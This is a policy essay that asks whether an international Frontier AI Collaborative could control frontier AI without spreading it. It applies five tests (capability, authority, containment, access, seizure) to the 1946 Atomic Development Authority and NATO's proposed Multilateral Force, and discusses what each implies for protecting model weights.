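# Can a multinational body hold powerful AI under legitimate control without spreading it?

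## The question, and five tests for answering it

A Frontier AI Collaborative is a proposed international body that would build or buy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and give its members access to it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketched it as one of four institutions the world might need, alongside a scientific panel, a standards organisation and a joint safety research project. They thought the Collaborative could spread useful technology and might also hold powerful AI under legitimate control, meaning control by rules and decision-makers whose authority members and enough outsiders accept.

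They left open whether that would work. They wrote that it depends on whether such a body can pursue technology strong enough to improve international stability while managing the proliferation of dangerous systems. International stability here means that no major power has a strong reason to race, threaten or strike first. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, whether by theft, copying, sharing or independent work.

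Ho and colleagues imagined a partnership between states and companies. Member states and development programmes would pool money, and AI companies would supply the models, either by selling the body access or by taking its funding to develop something new. Local businesses, charities and the governments of poorer countries would help it work out what people there need. The existing bodies they took as examples included Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, and the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Neither holds anything of military value. Their examples for controlling a dangerous technology came from nuclear history. They were the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, and an Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed but never created.

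### How shared AI might steady rival states

Ho and colleagues labelled this part of their paper speculative. It contains three different ideas about how the Collaborative could help.

The body could use access as a reward, offering membership and the use of its systems to countries that join a governance regime, for instance by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes a similar case for sharing AI resources to attract states that are not at the forefront of development. But the states whose restraint matters most in a race already have powerful AI, so the offer gives them little reason to join. The reward also loses value as good AI becomes cheap everywhere. Clare, Manning and Dennis note in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that people in over 150 countries have downloaded open-source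 models hundreds of millions of times.

A more ambitious idea relies on the coalition's own strength. A state that fears losing a race has a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. It would have less to fear if it could rely on a neutral coalition whose AI was roughly as good as the leader's. Ho and colleagues thought such a coalition might also moderate the power that a few rivals would otherwise concentrate in their own hands. But much depends on whether the coalition is seen as neutral. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, a 2022 model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, points to the particular dangers of closely matched competitors. If the great powers see the coalition as another close competitor, it could make the race worse.

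The remaining idea is protective use. The Collaborative could use its systems to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns, spot AI that has failed or is being misused, and check compliance with AI rules. Its experts would also get a head start in studying the threats that other people's AI will soon pose. Ho and colleagues expected this to matter most if dangerous models become cheap to train. They cited estimates that the cost of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years, so defenders would have four years to use the stronger system before far more groups could afford to train one like it.

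### Why the same body might spread the danger

Ho and colleagues' objection to their own proposal begins with the body's purpose. To be a stabilizing force, it has to give cutting-edge AI to a broad coalition. The AI also has to be powerful, and a system that can protect a country's infrastructure or police other AI systems will probably derive from a highly capable general-purpose model. Such a model is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both peaceful and harmful purposes. Software that finds flaws for repair can also find them for an attacker, so the protective system is itself dangerous in the wrong hands.

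A trained AI system can also be stolen or imitated. The system is a file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the file has the system. An outsider who cannot reach the file can ask the model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Each new member, office and user adds another opportunity to copy the weights or distill the model, so a body set up to keep powerful AI under control could end up spreading it.

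Ho and colleagues said this trouble arises if the most powerful systems are general-purpose, dual-use and easy to copy. A multinational body can do little about the first two conditions but something about copying, and most of their remedies address copying or the choice of members. They wanted the Collaborative to have a clear mandate, and members who understand the risks well enough to accept controls that reduce their own benefits, such as limits on moving the model weights. They would also exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only states that have already joined a governance regime. But a state excluded for its military ambitions has every reason to keep racing, and the coalition was supposed to calm fears of such states.

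*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since made it clearer what limits on moving weights would involve. It drafts rules for withstanding the world's most capable hacking institutions, modeled as the equivalent of 1,000 experts spending years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft keeps the weights in sealed zones, each inside a single facility, and physically limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large to send within that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across distant sites may prove infeasible under these rules, and they hope to have this level of security within reach by 2028 or 2029. These rules are awkward for a multinational body, because guarding the weights better means keeping them in fewer buildings, each of which is in a particular country.

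Ho and colleagues called the viability of the whole scheme "unclear". Discussing the standards organisation, they wrote that they could not tell which institutional processes would make it both legitimate and effective. The question comes from their 2023 paper, and although AI systems and institutions have changed since then, the trade-off remains. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) were still looking for ways to transfer technology without spreading dangerous capabilities.

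### Weights and uranium

Much of the thinking about shared control comes from nuclear history, so the limits of the comparison between AI and nuclear technology matter. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium because both depend on physical equipment that outsiders can, with effort, track. The comparison holds for the equipment, but a trained model is very different from enriched uranium.

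Inspectors can measure the uranium in a plant and compare it with the amount that should be there, so they can tell from a shortfall that something is wrong. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces Natural Resources Defense Council estimates that a 20-kiloton bomb contains between 5 and 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, depending on the builder's skill. IAEA safeguards also use a maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection. But someone who copies a weights file gets a perfect copy and leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copying.

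The copy also travels fast. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, and a line that carries ten gigabits per second moves a terabyte in about 13 minutes. (This is why a cap on outgoing data is worth having: at one megabit per second the same file needs about three months.)

Nuclear work leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and Wagman, in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, reports that laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on them. Newsday reported one such find, uranium particles at a site in Syria that may have belonged to a secret programme of the former government. Running a stolen AI model leaves no comparable trace. It requires chips and electricity, but so does running any other model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*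 (2025) concludes that monitoring the use of a model means monitoring every running copy, which is realistic only if the weights never leave a few known data centres.

Publishing a model's weights makes the loss permanent, because anyone may download an open-weight model and nobody can recall it afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation, since a release lets one person with moderate expertise skip the enormous computation that produced the model. AI also has nothing like the sharp line between civil and military programmes that nuclear controls rely on, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out.

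Some conclude from this that guarding weights is the wrong strategy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, that restrictions alone push users towards less visible systems, and that governments should focus on controlling hardware. This is a serious objection to a body whose authority rests on holding weights. But it does not show that the body should leave them unguarded, and chips and weights can be controlled at the same time.

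### The five tests

Nobody can say in general whether the balance is possible, but five questions help assess a particular institution, real or proposed.

1. Capability: is the technology strong enough to matter?
2. Authority: who decides, and who accepts their right to?
3. Containment: what stays inside?
4. Access: what do members receive?
5. Seizure: what happens when a member defects or a host takes the assets?

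Technology is strong enough to matter if a major power would behave differently because the body has it. For AI this bar keeps rising. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a body could pass the capability test one year and fail it the next without having lost anything. In December 2026 a small number of private companies hold frontier AI, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues note in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. A Collaborative would have to buy from these companies, fund them or outspend them.

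Authority depends partly on formal rules for votes, vetoes and appointments, and partly on whether outsiders believe it is legitimate. Clear rules do not guarantee that belief. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy failed because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists dominance by technologically advanced countries among the faults of AI governance today, and recommends wide participation as a source of legitimacy. A few like-minded states can decide faster than a broad group, but may find it harder to enlist the others later.

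Containment has to cover more than the weights, because a model's answers can leak through distillation and its developers' know-how can leak through staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that the methods behind better AI are not stored in any single file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass some of them on. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A joint project will find that hard if its members joined to learn and its staff eventually go home to a dozen countries. Such a body may well lose its methods even if it keeps its weights secure, so containment has to be assessed separately for each.

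Members can receive anything from money to a model's weights. Clare and colleagues distinguish between sharing the profits of AI, the use of it and the resources to build it. Sharing profits spreads no dangerous capability, but it gives recipients no say over the technology. With restricted access, chosen users query a model while its owner keeps the weights. This allows a good deal of work. Ho and colleagues thought that researchers could develop tests for dangerous behaviour this way, although studying a model's inner workings requires the weights. Restricted access also leaves members dependent on whoever can switch it off, and Clare and colleagues warn that leading states may use this dependence as leverage. A member that receives the weights does not depend on anyone for access, but the body can no longer control what the member does with them.

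Defection means that a member breaks the rules or walks out. Seizure means that a host or member state takes over shared facilities or technology for its own use. Both should be judged by what the offending state can do immediately afterwards and how the other members can respond. They can cut off a state that only ever had restricted access, but if it has the model weights, they can demand them back without being able to know whether it kept a copy. A host is in an even stronger position because its police can reach the data centre, its power supply and most of its staff. The other members therefore need either an essential part of the system that the host cannot reach or a threat that the host believes.

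## The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946

The Atomic Development Authority was an American proposal for a United Nations agency that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It dates from March 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons. The UN had just created an Atomic Energy Commission to look for ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful, and the State Department needed a plan to propose there. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked five consultants to write one. They were led by David Lilienthal, the chairman of a federal power agency. The others were three industrial executives and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

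Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in about seven weeks. It set out the plan for the Atomic Development Authority. No government has since offered to hand so much of a dangerous technology to an international body. MAGIC, a recent proposal for a single international developer of advanced AI, has a similar design.

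### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, which was that countries would promise not to build bombs and let inspectors check. A civil programme and a weapons programme share most of their steps, so an inspector at a national plant would have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant against diversion would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

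They also doubted that good scientists would become inspectors, because police work of this kind offered no discoveries and no future. Without good scientists, the inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting and could not search for types of factory they had never heard of. Each country would also own plants that stopped just short of making a bomb, and would suspect its neighbours of going further, which was itself a reason to start a secret programme.

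The consultants proposed that only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, so a national mine or reactor would be a violation whatever its purpose. Other countries could treat the opening of a national mine as a danger signal without having to prove bad intentions. The Authority would still carry out inspections, mostly by searching for raw materials and by observing licensed reactors when its engineers visited to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

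The Acheson-Lilienthal Report was too pessimistic about national plants. It called the chances of safety "hopeless" if nations kept the dangerous activities, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left many such plants in national hands under inspection, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The report's point that the same activity can serve a peaceful or a military purpose still holds, and it would apply to any technology whose peaceful and military versions look alike.

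### Where they drew the line

An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and using that material to build a weapon. The Authority would therefore take over uranium mining and refining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, operate large power reactors.

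This division was workable because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so controlling uranium meant controlling the whole field. The consultants added thorium because a country with some uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material. They expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change, so they wanted the Authority to do its own weapons research and be the first to know if something on the safe list had become dangerous.

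The weak point of the safe list was denaturing, which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope so that the material would still fuel a reactor but would be very hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process if it made a large effort. They guessed that a country diverting the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

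The government published the report on 28 March. By 9 April, General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, had gathered the project's leading scientists to reassess how much safety denaturing offered, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study of the episode as a precedent for AI, concludes that later experience has not supported the idea of denaturing. The consultants had expected to leave about half of all atomic power to nations and private firms. Without reliable denaturing, the Authority would have had to run much more of the industry itself or accept that its members' power stations could help them build a bomb.

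### Plants spread among rivals

The army of any country that hosted one of the Authority's plants could seize it. The consultants acknowledged this, and they thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. For protection, they proposed that the Authority's charter spread plants and stockpiles among nations in a "strategic balance". A state that seized the plants on its soil would then reveal its intentions at once, and its rivals could take over similar plants on theirs.

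The scheme depended on how long a state would need to make bombs after seizing the Authority's facilities. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, estimated that making enough to affect the outcome of a war would take a year or more. To protect that margin, the Authority would keep its stockpiles small and design its plants to be hard to convert to military use.

Three months later Baruch (1946), the American delegate to the UN commission, said in *The Baruch Plan* that a state might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. This is shorter than the consultants' estimate, but the two are compatible because he meant the time to a first bomb and they meant the time to a useful arsenal. Secret preparation is still a serious problem for the strategic balance, because a state could design its weapon, train its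 crews and build a workshop before seizing the plant. If that saved six months, it would have bombs six months before rivals who started work only on the day of the seizure. The rivals could avoid this by preparing in secret too, but that would bring back the competition that the Authority was supposed to end.

The balance also protected only the countries that hosted plants. A country without any would have nothing to take over, and would have to hope that a host defended it. The consultants promised only that none of the major powers would need to feel insecure.

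The plan's remedy for seizure was itself a form of proliferation. In March 1946 the large enrichment and plutonium plants were all in the United States. Several countries would have such plants and experienced staff under the plan, and Barnard and colleagues expected that no secrets about atomic energy would remain once the Authority was fully at work. They accepted this because they thought the American monopoly would end anyway, and that within five to twenty years the situation would have changed profoundly. The monopoly ended sooner than they expected, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

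### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he rewrote the proposal. The plan he presented to the commission on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority, its research and its scattered plants, but it left more of the mining and refining to private industry and made punishment for violations central.

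The original plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate penalties, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also wanted to stop the five permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to protect a violator. The audience received him warmly, but Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

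Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how once the control system had been agreed and was working. The earlier plan had already given the United States this advantage in timing. Acheson's committee stressed, in its letter introducing the consultants' report, that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. But Baruch's version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since Washington could have learned where the Soviet uranium was and then withdrawn.

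Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of steps. His proposal, relayed in an American diplomatic telegram (Smith, 1946), would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, the Security Council veto would stay, and no international agency would own anything. The United States would have given up its bombs while relying mainly on Soviet promises.

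In December 1946 the commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Its recommendations, quoted in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand, denied every government a veto over the control agency's work. But a control system was pointless without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions ended the plan. The commission formally existed until 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts.

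### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better-informed or better-organised negotiators would have succeeded. But some causes mattered more than others, and some had more to do with the circumstances of 1946 than with international control itself.

The dispute over the veto drew the most attention but was probably the least important. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann saw that a veto would make little difference in a crisis. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. Baruch had pressed the issue so hard in public that he could hardly compromise. The Soviet Union nevertheless had a sensible reason to want a veto over the agency's ordinary work. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a majority friendly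 to them could have decided where the Authority's geologists went and which countries got its plants. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that any such organisation would in reality be American.

The order of concessions was a deeper problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

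It is hard to think of an order of steps that would have satisfied both sides, because countries can hand over plants in step but cannot take back information. Acheson's committee estimated that the disclosures needed merely to discuss the plan might save a capable country a year out of five in building a bomb. The Soviet Union could not have taken back a map of its uranium mines either. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point in the transition. Soviet readers could infer that their own country would be at a disadvantage.

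Inspection would also have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, because the access needed to convince the United States that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have shown it what to bomb. This was a reasonable fear. Zaidi and Dafoe list several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, who favoured using force before the Soviet Union got the bomb.

Many American officials did not much want the plan to succeed. They saw the bomb as a cheap way to defend Europe after most of the army had gone home, and they expected to keep their lead in atomic weapons for years. Groves believed that the Soviet Union had only low-grade uranium and could not exploit it quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946, months before the December vote, the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

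On the other side, Joseph Stalin had committed himself after August 1945 to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he followed the talks closely, though he may not have thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

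This is the best explanation of why no redrafting could have saved the plan in 1946, but it should not be treated as the whole explanation. Historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and Gromyko was recalling events from four decades earlier. He also said that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons, so Soviet determination was partly a response to the American wish to keep a lead. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of Soviet spies in the bomb project, made each government more suspicious of the other.

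A more trusting Soviet leader would still have faced the problem of sequence, because he would have had to reveal his country's secrets to the only state with atomic bombs. This problem is therefore the one most likely to recur with AI. A country that leads in AI will want to see its rivals' data centres before it shares a model, while the rivals will want the model before they open their data centres.

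Zaidi and Dafoe also draw some encouragement from the episode. A plan this radical became the official policy of the country that would have had to give up the most, partly because the war and the destruction of two cities had made people receptive. But support was shallow, and secrecy did a good deal of harm. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. The scientists who championed international control spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law instead. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into a single case, noting that private companies are building AI, that much of the science is public, and that AI has produced nothing like Hiroshima to show people the danger.

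Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Later events fit that view, but the failure of the 1946 proposal is evidence only that such a monopoly is hard to agree on. The Authority was never created, so nobody learned whether it could have done its job.

### The Authority against the five tests

The Authority would have passed the capability test more easily than almost any body proposed since. It would have controlled all lawful uranium and weapons research, which would have changed the military plans of every major power. This control also made the Authority hard to create, because the United States would have had to give up its own.

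The design provided reasonably well for legitimate authority. The agency's staff would come from many countries, and a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as a congressional committee oversees an American department. But outsiders have to accept such rules, and the Soviet Union, the most important outsider, did not.

To contain the bomb, the Authority would have held the uranium, the plutonium and the means of making them, while the science was shared with everyone. That was a sound choice for a weapon that needs huge factories. It would be less sound for AI, because much of what a rival lacks is knowledge of the developers' methods.

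Members could have leased reactor fuel and obtained isotopes for medicine, and a country that hosted one of the Authority's plants would also have received the plant's electricity or steam. Members would not have been allowed fuel in a form ready for a bomb, but the failure of denaturing undermined this restriction.

The most original part of the plan was how it dealt with seizure. It assumed that a host country could not be stopped from seizing the Authority's facilities, and tried to ensure that the country would gain little from doing so for at least a year.

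### If the asset is a file

A state that seized a data centre running a frontier model could use the model the same day. The strategic balance might partly survive, since other hosts would have the same model and would be no worse off at first, but nobody would have a year to respond. Spreading the model among hosts would also make theft easier, and a secret theft would not give the warning that the consultants were counting on.

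Equal copies might not keep rivals equal for long, either. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that AI has no such obvious plateau. A state that used a seized model to speed up its own research could keep pulling ahead of hosts that followed the rules.

The delay would have to come from something else, such as encrypting the weights and dividing the keys among several countries so that no host could start the model alone. The warning time would then be however long the host needed to break the protection or train a substitute. The weights would be most vulnerable while the model was running, because the chips have to work with decrypted weights, and a host that took over a live system could try to extract them. The hardware would have to resist an attacker with physical possession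 and plenty of time.

Scarce chips could also slow down a state that seized a site. Copying a model takes few resources, but running a million copies takes many chips, so a body that kept each site small would limit what a host could do with the seized machines. This would work well against a small country but would do little against the United States or China, which could move the weights to their own large data centres.

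The members could also rely on the model going out of date. If training its successor required chips, data or staff from several hosts, a state that seized the current version would be cut off from the next one. At the pace Ho and colleagues described, the seized model might no longer be exceptional within a year or so. This would limit how long the state's advantage lasted, but it would not give the other members time to act before that advantage began.

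The consultants' rule about purpose and act would be easier to apply to AI than their map of plants. If only the international body could lawfully train models above a certain size, an unlicensed data centre big enough to train one would be a danger signal in itself. Building such a centre would take a state many months, so the other members would have warning if it set out to make its own model, but not if it took the file of a finished one.

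## NATO's plan for a jointly crewed nuclear fleet

The Multilateral Force was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear-armed ships that several NATO members would own, pay for and crew together. It was a smaller undertaking than the Atomic Development Authority and open only to allies, so it should have been easier to agree on. The United States proposed it in December 1960, pushed it on and off for four years, and gave it up without building a ship.

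The United States began placing nuclear weapons in Europe in 1954, because NATO did not think it could stop the larger Soviet armies without them, and by 1960 there were thousands. American forces kept the warheads, and only the President could release them for use. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes how this arrangement came under strain. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957 and aimed missiles at Western Europe, Europeans began to doubt that an American president would risk American cities to defend theirs. France tested a bomb in 1960. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that eight more countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade.

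The Americans worried most about West Germany. Kennedy told Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, that the fleet was partly meant to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own nuclear weapons, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. The concern was about what West Germany might do later. It had promised in 1954 not to make such weapons, and American intelligence found no sign in 1963 that it planned to. But Thomas Hughes, the State Department's head of intelligence, thought West Germany was the only NATO country that had consistently sought a wider nuclear role. Walt Rostow, another official, said that the Germans wanted "first-class citizenship". The fleet would give them a share in nuclear weapons so that they would not build their own. Ho and colleagues later suggested a similar exchange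 for AI, in which countries would get access in return for restraint.

### Twenty-five ships

In 1960, Secretary of State Christian Herter first offered five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles, as Kustnetsov (2004) recounts in *The Multilateral Force debates*. In early 1963, Kennedy switched to a plan for 25 surface ships with eight Polaris missiles each, or 200 in total. *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reported that the vessels would probably be redesigned cargo ships, and that either NATO or a consortium of the contributing countries would own them and their missiles.

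*The Merchant Mission and the Multilateral Force*, the State Department's record of a White House meeting in February 1963, gives cost estimates from Livingston Merchant, the ambassador whom Kennedy sent to Europe to promote the plan. Merchant estimated that eight submarines would cost $1.8 billion and the 25 ships a little more. At 16 missiles per submarine, as in Herter's offer, the submarines would have carried 128 missiles, and the ships would have carried 200. European shipyards could also have built some of the ships, while the submarines had to come from American yards.

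The governments never settled how to divide the cost. In a 1963 letter published by the State Department, Kennedy wrote that West Germany and the United States would together cover "much more than half" of the effort. Britain was willing to pay 10 per cent, according to Kustnetsov, and Greece and Turkey wanted to join only if the Americans helped with their costs.

Each ship would have a crew from several countries, so that no ship belonged in practice to one navy. The State Department's *Instructions for the Permanent Representative to the North Atlantic Council (Finletter)* extended this to the teams handling the missiles. The US Navy tested the idea for 18 months from June 1964 on a guided missile destroyer, the Claude V. Ricketts. About half the crew were American, and the rest came from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. Belgium declined to take part, as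 Rusk noted in *Approval for Mixed-Manning Demonstration*. The captain and his deputy were American and everyone used English, according to The Big Nickel's *Mixed Manning Demonstration Was a Success*.

The Press's *Mixed-Manning "Feasible"* (1965) reported no morale problems. *In Common Cause* (2005), a historical study of the trial, calls it a considerable success but finds inherent long-term disadvantages in mixed crews. The sailors could evidently work together, but their governments still had to agree on who could order them to fire.

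### The firing rule

Kennedy's negotiators proposed that the fleet fire only if all the participating governments agreed, which would have given each of them, including the United States, a veto.

This rule gave an ally very little. The Europeans feared that the United States would hold back in a war over Europe, and the rule let it hold back the fleet as well. An ally could veto the fleet's use, but the United States could still have fired its own weapons without asking, and Kustnetsov puts the American share of NATO's nuclear weapons at 95 per cent even with the fleet in service. The Germans also disliked letting other Europeans veto the use of nuclear weapons on German territory.

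Before Merchant left for Europe, Kennedy wondered whether the force could have any real attraction unless the United States gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for giving it up.

Majority voting would have given the Europeans real power, because they could have launched nuclear missiles over American objections. It would also have created a new nuclear power in which West Germany had a vote. The Soviet Union might well have retaliated against the United States for a launch it had opposed. Rostow later wrote that no president would hand anyone else "the right to determine when we are engaged in a nuclear war". Weighted votes, such as those the satellite organisation Intelsat later used, would not have solved this, since the American share would either have been large enough to block a launch or not. The United States would not give up its veto over launches, although Baruch had demanded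 in 1946 that the Soviet Union give up a veto over punishment.

American officials tried to avoid the choice by hinting that the veto might be temporary. George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, said that the United States would keep it "initially", as Time reported in *NATO Facts Without Flowers*. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, supported offering to abandon the veto later, but in June 1963 he told Kennedy in *The MLF and the European Tour* that the offer was "a debating trick, for the present". The offer was too vague to satisfy Europeans who wanted control, and it gave the Soviet Union reason to expect that the veto would eventually go.

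Besides the veto, the United States had physical custody of the warheads, as American law required. The fleet would have needed a change in that law. Merchant and his colleague Gerard Smith argued that the plan would lose much of its political effect if Americans kept their special control over the warheads on board. Kennedy appeared to accept their argument, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. Without custody, American control would have depended on a vote at the top. A vote is weaker than custody because it stops a launch only if the crews obey the result, whereas a government that holds the warheads can stop the launch itself.

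### Why support faded

Bundy reported in a June 1963 memorandum that almost nobody of political standing in Britain personally favoured the fleet. The Germans usually said they had to approve it to keep the Americans happy, and the Italians had no enthusiasm for it. Support came from foreign ministries and hardly ever from the treasuries and defence ministries that would have to pay for it. Bundy added that the fleet was not militarily necessary, and that the administration had said so too often to claim otherwise.

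The firing rule explains only part of this. Rostow thought the Germans did not regard control as urgent and mainly wanted to tie the United States to their defence. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer accepted the American veto in April 1963, and in late 1964 Ball reported in *Conclusions from Conversations in Bonn and Berlin on MLF* that the German government was still eager to go ahead. So Germany, the ally that mattered most, would have accepted the fleet with the veto. The veto did more harm elsewhere, because it gave other governments little in return for their money and strengthened the French view that the fleet was an attack on France's own nuclear programme.

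Britain saw the fleet as an expensive response to a German threat that did not exist, and thought that taking part might make the Germans want nuclear weapons. It proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, built mainly from British bombers and British and American submarines. In the autumn of 1964, France threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, if West Germany joined the American fleet.

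That November, Bundy proposed a compromise in *NATO Nuclear Policy*. The United States would keep a veto over any firing, and each major European participant would have one over the parts of the force to which it had contributed heavily. This would have reduced the number of governments that could block a particular missile. A few weeks later, in *MLF*, Bundy told President Johnson that he knew of "not one hardened supporter" in the Senate, which would have to approve the plan. If Johnson stopped pushing hard, he wrote, there would be opportunities for "gradual and ceremonial burial". In December Johnson dropped the deadline and stopped pressing the allies.

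### The Soviet objection

The Soviet Union considered the fleet itself a form of proliferation. The diplomat Georgi Kornienko said that physical contact with nuclear weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, predicted that the Germans would first get the unanimity rule replaced with majority voting, which would remove the American veto.

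The American and Soviet governments meant different things by proliferation. Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that it occurred when a country without nuclear weapons acquired its own, or gained the power to fire someone else's without an existing nuclear power's consent. By that definition, a fleet with an American veto was not proliferation. Kosygin objected to West German access in any form. Johnson's definition was clearer, but the fleet would satisfy it only as long as the veto lasted, and Dobrynin had good reason to doubt that it would.

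American officials could not tell whether the Soviet protests were sincere or meant to divide NATO. Bundy thought most of the protests were tactical, though based on a real fear of Germany. In October 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his allies that he could accept NATO's nuclear sharing if a treaty kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Poland objected fiercely, and East Germany wanted the Soviet Union to at least keep opposing nuclear sharing publicly.

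### Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The dispute held up the treaty that became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. A Soviet draft of September 1965 denied countries without nuclear weapons any right to participate in the weapons' "ownership, control or use". Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, feared that this wording would outlaw NATO's existing arrangements as well as the fleet. But he also saw a possible trade in which the United States would give up the fleet in return for the Soviet Union dropping the wording.

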